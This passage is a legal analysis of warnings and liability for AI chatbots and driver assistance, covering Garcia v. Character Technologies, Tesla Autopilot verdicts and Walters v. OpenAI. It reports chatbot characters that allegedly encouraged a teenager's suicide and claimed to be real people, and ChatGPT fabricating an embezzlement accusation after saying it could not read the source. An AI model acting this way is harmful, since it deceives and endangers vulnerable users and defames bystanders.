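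Garcia also alleges that after Sewell mentioned suicide, the Dany character kept returning to the subject. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away because of trouble at school. He found it five days later and told Dany that he would come home to her. The character urged him to, and he died moments later.

Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her claims included design defect, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. She said she had never accepted any terms herself, and she cancelled any agreement Sewell might have made.

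### What the judge decided

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had produced evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a claim. In her *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue.

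On strict liability, Conway held that the app was a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She treated several complaints as being about design: that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Garcia's objections to particular remarks about sex and suicide concerned content, but Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

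The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole case, because users have a right to receive what the characters say. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected, without explaining what made the output expressive. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company that leaves a decision to a language model has made an expressive choice of its own.

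The free-speech organisation FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls this analysis "cursory". The criticism has some force, because a reader's interest in receiving a story does not obviously depend on how it was produced. But when Garcia's lawyers tested the app, they created a character with instructions never to kiss anyone, and it kissed the test user after a few exchanges. If the output contradicts the character's written instructions, it is hard to say whose idea it expresses. The company could still raise the defence again with evidence.

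Under Florida negligence law, someone without custody of a person generally has no duty to prevent that person's suicide, and Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of Sewell. Conway instead relied on a broader Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk, and who can control that risk, must take care to reduce it. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers before they released the app. This duty does not depend on the app being a product, so her negligence claim could have survived even if an appeal court had called the app a service.

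No appeal court considered the order. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the judge dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and the filings contained no admission of liability. The order therefore remains one trial judge's view of untested allegations. Other courts can follow it but don't have to. Law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs "false hope".

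In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced on 12 October that it had filed for bankruptcy and would shut the app down if nobody made a suitable bid. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company that files, which creates a further problem for later families. Conway had also let Garcia sue Google, both as a component supplier and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies, and that part of her order may now matter more to new plaintiffs. Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit* describes a suit filed in California in August 2026 that names Google and the founders as well as the company.

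### Is a chatbot a product?

The first question is whether the chatbot is a product, because the *Restatement* rule against waiving injury claims applies only to products. If the chatbot is a service, or if its answers are only information, the injured person cannot rely on that rule or on strict liability. She must prove negligence, and the company can rely on any release of negligence claims that the state will enforce. Florida enforces many such releases against adults. In *Sanislo v. Give Kids the World* (2015), its Supreme Court upheld a charity's release even though the form never mentioned negligence.

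The leading case on information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms and became so ill from eating them that both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the publisher. It treated the printed book, but not the ideas in it, as a product, and it feared that liability without fault would discourage people from publishing. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. The readers had argued that the publisher should at least have warned them that it hadn't verified the contents. The court rejected that argument too, so on its reasoning a publisher of information does not need a disclaimer.

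The court distinguished the mushroom encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products. It compared a chart, as a technical tool, to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software might count as a product if it failed to do what its makers had designed it to do.

Judges have applied these ideas differently in social media cases. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California trial judge found Facebook closer to a service because it connects people, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. Later that year, Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles rejected product liability claims in a large group of cases over teenagers' use of social media, but allowed a negligence claim to proceed. A month later, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reached a different result in the parallel federal litigation.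 She examined individual features, such as age checks and parental controls, instead of classifying each platform as a whole, and asked whether each feature resembled one found in a physical object. Conway cited her decision and took a similar approach.

A chatbot company can make a strong case from *Winter*. Sewell's injuries came from words, and courts have refused to treat the ideas in books, films and games as products, even after readers, viewers or players killed someone. The line between design and expression is much less clear for a chatbot than for a social network, since designing a chatbot largely means deciding how it will talk. Making a character say "um", for example, is both a design choice and a choice of words. The notice that everything the characters say is made up also helps the company, because it likens the app to novels and films, whose publishers aren't strictly liable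 for their plots.

Garcia's best answer is that Putnam merely sold someone else's book, while Character Technologies built, trained and controlled the system that produced the text. The company distributed the same app to millions of people, and only it could test the app for dangers or spread the cost of injuries across its users. In a 2023 interview that Garcia quotes, Shazeer called it "a product first company". Some of her complaints, such as the alleged lack of age checks, can also be proved without judging any of the text the system produced.

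Garcia's argument is most convincing for features like age checks and weakest where the alleged defect is a false statement. The woman who took methotrexate daily would call the missing check against drug labels a design defect. The company would reply that bad information injured her, much as it injured the mushroom pickers. Conway's order does not decide between these descriptions. A court might find *Winter*'s compass analogy helpful here, because someone who asks for a dose wants a tool that returns the right number, unlike someone who talks to Dany for a story.

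### What the notice warned about

Conway did not discuss the "made up" notice in her order, so its value as a warning remains undecided. The notice warns of one risk, that a statement may be false. Sewell's mother blames his death on other risks: that a teenager might become dependent on a character, and that the character might draw him into sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Someone can know that a character is fictional and still become attached to it.

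The company could have argued that Sewell understood what he was using. He wrote under invented names such as Aegon and Daenero, which suggests he knew he was taking part in a story. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that he knew Dany was not a real person. Under Florida law, a user's knowledge of a risk defeats a claim for failure to warn about it. If the report is right, it also weakens the deception claim, which Conway allowed partly because Garcia alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real. But the report does little to answer the claim that nobody warned the family about dependence, because he and his parents could have known that Dany was fictional without knowing that he might be unable to stop.

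Shazeer and De Freitas had reason to know this, because they co-wrote a Google paper on LaMDA, the chatbot system they had worked on there. The paper, which the complaint quotes, says that people bring social expectations to humanlike systems "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". A notice that everything is made up could therefore completely correct a user's false belief without weakening the user's attachment.

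The notice also reached the user rather than a parent. A parent could have taken the phone away months earlier, but would not have seen the notice without opening the app. Parents could see the app-store rating, which Garcia says recommended the app for children of 12 and over until about July 2024. Whether a parent saw the notice matters legally because, as Conway explained, under Florida law a person who fails to read a product's warning generally cannot blame its inadequacy for the injury. The defendants wanted Garcia to allege that she habitually read warnings or monitored her son's technology. Conway did not require that, and accepted Garcia's allegation that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger. At trial Garcia would have needed to prove it, perhaps by showing how she had handled other apps.

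The characters contradicted even the notice's limited message. Garcia alleges that many of them insist they are real people when asked. In August 2024 one of her testers, posing as a 13-year-old, asked a featured character called Mental Health Helper whether it was a real doctor. It answered, "Hello, yes I am a real person, I'm not a bot." The app also displayed the three dots that messaging services use to show somebody is typing. The test took place six months after Sewell's death, so it is evidence of how the app behaved but not of what any character told him.

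Courts have long accepted that a company can undo its own warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the maker of an antibiotic that could cause a fatal blood disease. The label disclosed the danger, but the jury could find that heavy promotion had led doctors to disregard it. A chatbot company might reply that a character who claims to be real is only playing a part. That argument is plausible for a fantasy character, such as a queen with dragons, but much weaker for one that offers mental health advice, because a user who asks whether it is real may be seeking exactly the information the notice is supposed to provide.

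Michigan Public (2024) reported that by December 2024 the app displayed a longer notice that the chatbot was not a real person, that users should "treat everything it says as fiction", and that they should not rely on its output as fact or advice. The new wording dealt better with the false therapists but still did not mention dependence or self-harm. In federal court, Garcia could not have used it to prove that the old warning was inadequate, because the rules of evidence exclude later improvements for that purpose.

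A better warning might not have been enough. The complaint proposes design changes, such as making characters identify themselves as AI when asked and limiting sexual material to adults. The app already had a filter that could block replies, and it blocked replies eight times in one test of under an hour. In November 2025 the company restricted open-ended chats for under-18s, although the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) objects that the limit applies only to users who report being under 18.

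### A child's contract and the arbitration clause

Sewell's age gave his mother a way around the terms of service that did not depend on whether Character.AI was a product. In most states, including California, minors can disaffirm their contracts, and Garcia disaffirmed Sewell's in her complaint. Conway noted this when she allowed a claim for unjust enrichment over Sewell's fees and data, but she did not decide whether the disaffirmance was valid.

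Disaffirmance works well against a liability cap, because a court that accepts it disregards the cap. It works less well against an arbitration clause, which the Supreme Court treats as a separate agreement inside the larger contract. An arbitrator normally decides whether the whole contract is invalid, while a court decides challenges to the arbitration clause itself. Many companies add a *delegation clause*, which sends those challenges to the arbitrator too, unless the person specifically challenges the delegation clause. A child who cancels a contract may therefore still have to ask an arbitrator whether the cancellation is valid.

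A Texas case tested this after two families sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over companion chatbots in December 2024. Google and the founders argued that the terms required private arbitration of the parents' claims too, even though the parents had never signed them, as MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025) reports. Judge Roy Payne sent the claims to arbitration in April 2025 in a brief order without written reasons, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025).

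One of the mothers, Doe (2025), later told a Senate committee about the suit over her son, who has autism. According to Ars Technica, she said the company had relied on a $100 liability cap in terms he accepted at 15. The company denied ever asserting that the cap applied to her case.

Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports that an arbitrator found one child's claims fell outside the arbitration provision, and that the court let those claims resume in October 2025. Getting back to court had taken the family about six months. The arbitrator's finding might have rested on the child's age or on the wording of the clause, and an arbitrator's award does not bind other courts. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the case produced no judgment on whether a child can cancel a chatbot's terms.

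Judges in other cases involving minors disagree about whether a judge or an arbitrator should decide. In *Bishop v. SZ DJI* (2025), another judge in the same Texas district refused to order arbitration over an injury involving a camera drone. Only the family's minor son had accepted the app's terms, and Haynes Boone reports that the court found he had validly disaffirmed them. In *Melendez*, a dispute over minors' enrolment contracts, a New York judge also kept the question for himself. According to Morvillo Abramowitz (2025), he reasoned that if the minors could reject the contracts, the arbitration clauses would not bind them either.

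Gonzalez Rogers took the opposite view in *Williams v. Moon Active* in December 2025. *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2025) explains that a minor had disaffirmed "all contracts" with the company. The judge treated this as a challenge to the whole contract and left the question to the arbitrator. Garcia's complaint used similarly broad language, cancelling any agreements "in their entirety". Under *Williams*, a family that wants a judge to decide should reject the delegation clause specifically.

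The law also differs when a parent signs for a child. In *Global Travel Marketing v. Shea* (2005), Florida's Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause that a mother had signed before a safari on which hyenas killed her 11-year-old son. Three years later, in *Kirton v. Fields*, the same court refused to enforce a father's release of liability after his 14-year-old died on an all-terrain vehicle at a motor sports park. The court reasoned that an arbitration clause only changes where the child's claim is heard, while a release gives the claim up. Florida has since passed a law allowing parents to sign narrower releases. If other courts draw the same distinction, a company that gets a parent to click through its terms may still keep the case away from a jury, but its liability cap may offer little protection.

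The appeals courts may soon give clearer guidance. In October 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel heard a dispute over whether children had agreed to arbitrate gambling claims involving the gaming platform Roblox. Law360's *9th Circ. Doubts Kids Agreed To Arb. Roblox Gambling Claims* reports that one judge asked if the company's side wanted nine-year-olds to testify about whether they had entered a contract.

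## Tesla's Autopilot: a duty on the driver to supervise

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. It isn't generative AI, but it is relevant because Tesla's instruction to supervise the system is much like a chatbot company's instruction to check the output, and juries have already considered Tesla's. Of the chatbot cases, *Garcia* settled before trial and *Raine* has not reached trial. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025 that an inattentive driver was mostly to blame for a fatal crash, but still found Tesla liable for about $243 million.

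### The crash on Card Sound Road

Judge Beth Bloom summarised the facts, most of them undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road. He pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62, which suspended the speed control but left the automatic steering on. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

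McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and that driving safely was his responsibility even with Autopilot on. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm about them. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) explained that the detection came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not control the brakes.

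### The instructions and the strikeouts

The owner's manual, which drivers could open on the touchscreen, said the steering feature was for use "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". It warned that ignoring this could cause injury or death. Drivers had to accept on the touchscreen the feature's limits before using it for the first time, and a message told them to keep their hands on the wheel each time they switched it on. According to Tesla, McGee received one audible and four visual alerts in the 75 seconds before the crash.

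The software did not enforce the manual's rule about roads, so Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road. It enforced the rule about attention only weakly. If a driver ignored repeated alerts, the car switched off the automatic steering for the rest of the drive (a "strikeout" in the court papers). McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use.

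### Why the case went to a jury

Tesla asked Bloom to rule in its favour without a trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. She refused to do so for the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims, because an accident can have more than one legal cause and the plaintiffs had expert evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent.

Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn, because every driver knows it is dangerous to stop watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant question was whether people knew it was dangerous to rely on Autopilot to prevent a collision. Tesla's marketing made that debatable. In a company video, Tesla had said that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons", and Elon Musk, the chief executive, had said that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of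 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. That share is worrying, but it is weak evidence of what the average American buyer believed.

There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's remarks. Bloom considered this irrelevant to whether the danger was obvious, since that depends on what a reasonable person would know. But the lack of evidence did make it harder to argue that the marketing had misled McGee himself.

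Bloom's most useful ruling for other technologies concerned the on-screen messages, which told drivers to pay attention but didn't mention the risk of injuring or killing someone if they failed to. She found the messages "more akin to instructions than warnings" and refused to treat them as adequate without a trial. The manual did describe the danger, but McGee had never read it. Failing to read a warning usually defeats a failure-to-warn claim in Florida, as Conway had noted in *Garcia* a month earlier. Bloom applied an exception for cases where the maker's own choices may have kept the user from reading the warning, because an expert had testified that the electronic manual was hard to use. After the trial, Tesla made the good point that McGee hadn't read the paper manuals for his other cars either.

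Benavides and Angulo's claim of negligent misrepresentation against Tesla failed because Florida requires claimants to have relied on the false statement themselves. They were bystanders, and neither had relied on anything Tesla said about the car.

### Could the car have enforced its own rules?

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads (geofencing). They also wanted better monitoring of drivers and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, as Cadillac already did.

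Tesla answered that of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only one, a Cadillac, had geofencing, and it allowed hands-free driving. Only four models used a camera to monitor the driver. Tesla also said that no car on sale in 2019 could have stopped in time, especially with the driver's foot on the accelerator. These comparisons mattered because Florida law requires juries to consider the state of the art when the product was made.

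The braking argument looks weak on this evidence. Geofencing was clearly possible, but the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot. The proposal to disable automatic steering for a week after three forced shutdowns is more persuasive. It needed no new sensor, because the car already counted McGee's forced shutdowns. It might well have kept him from using Autopilot that night, though it is uncertain whether he would then have watched the road.

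The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later reached a similar view of the monitoring, concluding that Autopilot made drivers confident but did not do enough to keep them attentive. Tesla recalled 2.3 million cars over the problem in 2023, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla objects that the agency's investigation did not concern the crash and came years after it.

### How 33% of the blame became $243 million

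The jury put McGee's share of the fault at 67% and Tesla's at 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Of this, $70 million was for Angulo and the remaining $59 million for Benavides's death. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, which gives the following division:

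| | Compensation | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benavides's death | $59.0m | $19.5m | $39.5m |
| Angulo's injuries | $70.0m | $23.1m | $46.9m |
| Total | $129.0m | $42.6m | $86.4m |

Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial. Tesla owed only its own share, so the plaintiffs could not collect the other $86.4 million from the company. McGee's duty to supervise therefore saved Tesla about two-thirds of the compensation.

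It did not reduce the $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to $242.6 million. Punitive damages punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The jury could award them for gross negligence, which the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) describes as conduct so reckless that it amounted to "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives or safety. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

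### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the jury's findings (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Florida's attorney general has also submitted arguments to the court. Electrek reports that these arguments overlap with a failed Florida bill that would have limited the liability of makers of such driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances.

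The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July by the business federation, supports Tesla on both liability and punitive damages. The Chamber argues that people already knew in 2019 that drivers had to supervise these systems, so no ordinary buyer would have expected the car to overrule a driver who was accelerating. It also argues that carmakers will leave out safety features if adding one exposes them to claims for not adding more. This second argument is stronger against the braking claim than against the claim that Tesla should have locked out drivers who kept ignoring alerts, because a lockout would only have made Tesla's own supervision rule harder to evade.

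Comparative fault could also affect the punitive damages. Florida usually caps them at three times the compensation. Tesla says the cap should be based on compensation after the deduction for McGee's fault, which would limit punitive damages to $127.7 million and Tesla's total liability to about $170 million. If the court based the cap on the full $129 million in compensation, the limit would be $387 million and the punitive award would be within it. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of compensation it owes, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

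Tesla's best precedent is *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot death. The court noted that Tesla had "repeatedly warned against misuse" and followed industry practice. Warnings may therefore protect a company better against punitive damages than against compensatory damages. No decision in the *Benavides* appeal has been reported.

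### Two juries that sided with Tesla

Justine Hsu's lawsuit against Tesla is the clearest example of a supervision instruction working as a defence. Her Model S swerved into a kerb on a Los Angeles-area street in 2019 while Autopilot was on, and the airbag broke her jaw. In April 2023 a state jury found that Autopilot had not failed to perform safely and that Tesla had not deliberately concealed facts from her, and it awarded her nothing. Tesla had pointed out that its manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself, and they blamed distraction for the crash.

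The second case, decided in Riverside, California, that October, is less informative about such instructions. Micah Lee died and two passengers were injured when his Model 3 left a highway, hit a tree and caught fire. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot had steered the car off the road. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that Autopilot might not have been on. The jury found that the car had no manufacturing defect, meaning no departure from Tesla's own design. It could find this without deciding whether the design was safe or the warnings were adequate. In *Benavides*, Bloom had dismissed the manufacturing claim, so the trial was about those questions.

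The Riverside jury split nine to three in clearing Tesla after several days of deliberation, although Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* says it "had no trouble" doing so. The article is more persuasive in distinguishing *Benavides* as the first of these trials in which the victim was a third party. Jurors who blame a driver for ignoring instructions may hesitate to leave the driver's victims with the loss.

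### California's case against the names

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the feature names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's website said that the features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The department argued that this disclaimer contradicted the names and therefore didn't cure the problem.

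An administrative law judge agreed that the marketing was misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department adopted the finding in December 2025, but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. Tesla objected that no customer had come forward to complain. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its dealer licence.

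Tesla's objection has more force in a private lawsuit than before a licensing authority, which can act on the advertising itself. In a case brought by buyers, Tesla is arguing that there is no proof they all saw the statement at issue on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

### From drivers to chatbot users

Bloom's distinction between instructions and warnings could apply directly to chatbots. A line beneath the chat box asking users to check important information is an instruction, and on her reasoning a Florida jury could find it inadequate. It would need to mention the danger of not checking, for example that a wrong dose can kill.

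McGee's strikeouts also resemble the referrals in *Raine*, where OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times. In both cases the company's records may show that a warning wasn't working, and a jury may then expect more than another warning. But a Tesla can sense whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, while a chatbot usually can't tell whether a user has checked an answer with a pharmacist.

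A chatbot is also harder to restrict to its stated purpose. A car can check its position against a map, but a chatbot may not be able to tell whether a question about a lethal dose comes from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger. Age checks and limits on repeated attempts to get around a refusal are closer to geofencing, because the company can apply them without guessing why someone is asking.

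Nobody disputed that a Model S is a product or that the crash caused physical injury. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot may have to establish that the chatbot is a product, and even then will usually have a weaker claim if they lost only money.

Drivers also have training, a licence and a legal duty to watch the road, which made it easier to give McGee 67% of the blame. A chatbot user usually hasn't passed any test and may be asking because she doesn't know the answer. But she has more time to catch a mistake than a driver, who may have only a second or two to correct the car. The woman with the methotrexate prescription could have read the label before taking the tablet.

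The largest difference from most chatbot suits is that the victims, Benavides and Angulo, were bystanders. They had accepted no terms, so Tesla had no waiver to use against them, and the jury assigned them none of the blame. Most people suing chatbot companies are users or their families. If McGee, the driver, had been injured and sued, his 67% share of the fault would have reduced his award, and a Florida law passed in 2023 would now bar him from recovering anything.

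## Walters v. OpenAI: error warnings as a defence to a false statement

In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because the company had warned the reader about errors, even though a person falsely accused of a crime by a chatbot is usually a bystander, like the victims in *Benavides*. Someone else types the question, sees the warnings and reads the answer, and the accused may not hear about it for months. Accuracy warnings are much more relevant here than in *Raine* or *Garcia*, because the alleged harm came from a false statement, which is the risk such warnings describe.

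Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. The speaker must have been at fault and must have published the statement, meaning communicated it to at least one other person. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) explain in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that a chatbot's answer to a single user can count as publication.

### What Riehl asked and what he saw

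Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated American radio shows about gun rights. His friend Frederick Riehl edited AmmoLand.com, a gun-rights news site, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a campaign group. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued Bob Ferguson, then Washington State's attorney general, over his office's investigations into it. Riehl had read the press release and wanted ChatGPT to summarise the legal complaint.

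According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), Riehl next pasted in sections of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation and pasted only a link. ChatGPT replied within a second that it had no internet access and could not read documents. After two more attempts with the same link, it produced a summary anyway, according to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). This summary said the foundation was accusing Walters of embezzling its money, but the real complaint had nothing to do with him. When Riehl asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, some 20 months before the foundation sued.

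Riehl had been warned repeatedly that ChatGPT could be wrong. A notice about incorrect information appeared when users signed up or logged in. He had accepted the terms of use in January 2023 and again on the day of the conversation, when he bought a subscription. A line under the text box read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." He also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional" answers. He had the real complaint, established within about 90 minutes that ChatGPT's accusation was false, and never published it. He and Walters later tried to make ChatGPT repeat the mistake, but OpenAI says there is no evidence that it ever did.

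Walters sued in Georgia. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that in January 2024 the court refused, without giving reasons, to dismiss the case. After both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, given when the undisputed facts leave a jury nothing to decide.

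### Could a reader have taken it as fact?

Cason first held that the output had no defamatory meaning. The test in Georgia is whether a reasonable reader could have understood it as stating "actual facts" about Walters, and she applied it to a reader in Riehl's position. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her description of that reader as someone who knew about ChatGPT's fictional answers "from past experience" and had received repeated disclaimers. Such a person, she wrote, would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. She also relied on ChatGPT's replies that it could not open the link and had no information about the period, and on Riehl's own disbelief.

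The general disclaimers were therefore only part of the evidence, and probably not the strongest part. The line under the text box appeared beneath both the accurate summary and the false one, so Riehl could not use it to decide which to doubt. The reply about the link showed him that ChatGPT had not read the document it was about to summarise. He did not need a disclaimer to disbelieve the summary, since he could compare it with the complaint. OpenAI's expert pointed to such details when he testified, according to the ABA Journal, that the output contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags".

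Some lawyers read the decision more broadly. The law firm Benesch says that in the court's view the disclaimer "effectively refuted" any claim that a reasonable reader would take the chatbot's statements as fact. Every major chatbot has such a disclaimer, so hardly any suit of this kind could succeed if that were the rule. Goldman agrees that if disclaimers are enough, "this litigation genre is moot", but he thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance. Cason's description of the reader supports that view.

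Walters argued that a jury should decide the question. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes a filing in which his lawyers wrote, "Research tools are not works of fiction." They argued that a user would reasonably expect facts from a research tool. This is persuasive as a general point, because Character.AI notified users that they were reading fiction, whereas ChatGPT had just summarised a legal document correctly. It is much less persuasive about Riehl, who knew that this particular answer was wrong.

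Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* adds that the claim failed for lack of publication because Riehl never passed the accusation on. The other accounts of the order do not mention this, and it would be an odd ground because OpenAI's system had already communicated the accusation to Riehl.

### How the judge measured care

Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. To assess negligence, she compared it with a reasonable publisher in its position, one that used the skill and experience normal in its profession. Walters had to show what such a publisher would have done and how OpenAI had fallen short, but he had no evidence of either. OpenAI's expert, Jules White, testified that the company led the industry in reducing mistakes of this kind, and Walters offered no one to contradict him. White wrote in his report that it was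 "nearly impossible" to predict and prevent every such error, and that a developer could not feasibly check the accuracy of each answer as the model produced it.

Walters mainly argued that releasing a system known to make things up was negligent in itself. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because any company operating a language model would be liable for the model's mistakes, however careful the company had been.

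Cason counted warnings to users as part of that care. In a sentence that Bar and Bench quotes, she based her finding on OpenAI's "industry-leading efforts" to reduce false output and on its "robust and recurrent warnings". The sentence does not settle whether the warnings would have been enough if OpenAI had made little technical effort. They probably should not be, because they never reached Walters and could protect him only by changing what Riehl believed or did. If a company relied on warnings alone, a stranger's reputation would depend on how careful its users were.

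A better-prepared plaintiff might also have questioned the design, since ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link and then summarised the document anyway. An expert could have considered whether a careful developer in 2023 would have made the system keep to its first reply, which would have prevented this error without real-time fact-checking. Goldman argues that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry practice against which it is compared, so it will nearly always meet the standard, while smaller companies may not.

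Cason classed Walters as a public figure, so under the First Amendment he also had to show *actual malice* by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Cason found "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false. She also cited the company's efforts to prevent errors and to warn about them. She required awareness that the particular statement was probably false. A warning that covers every answer is poor evidence of that, though it could have counted against OpenAI because it proves the company knew that ChatGPT makes things up.

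The last ground was the lack of recoverable damages, which did not depend on the disclaimers. Walters conceded that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual loss. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, as Georgia law requires. American law sometimes presumes harm from a defamatory statement, but on a matter of public concern the plaintiff must also show actual malice. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) describes the grounds as three independent reasons why the claim could not succeed. Walters would thus have lost even if ChatGPT had carried no warning. The ruling, like the order in *Garcia*, does not bind other courts.

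### When the reader believes the answer

Two years before the ruling, Henderson and colleagues thought that a disclaimer like ChatGPT's would not protect the company from a defamation claim "except in very specific circumstances". In their view, a disclaimer matters only if it leads the user to understand that the output is untrue, and many users will dismiss it as boilerplate. Riehl's case meets this condition, although he disbelieved the output at least as much because of the real complaint as because of the disclaimer.

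Lemley and his two co-authors give several reasons why other readers may be less sceptical. A model's false statements read just like its true ones, often with invented quotations and sources. ChatGPT's older model generated a false claim that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. OpenAI advertised "Instant Answers" in its app-store listing. Even lawyers had relied on ChatGPT for court filings and been sanctioned for citing cases that did not exist. Not everyone saw the prominent notice on the home page, either. One of the co-authors had used a paid account for months and seen only the small line at the bottom of each chat.

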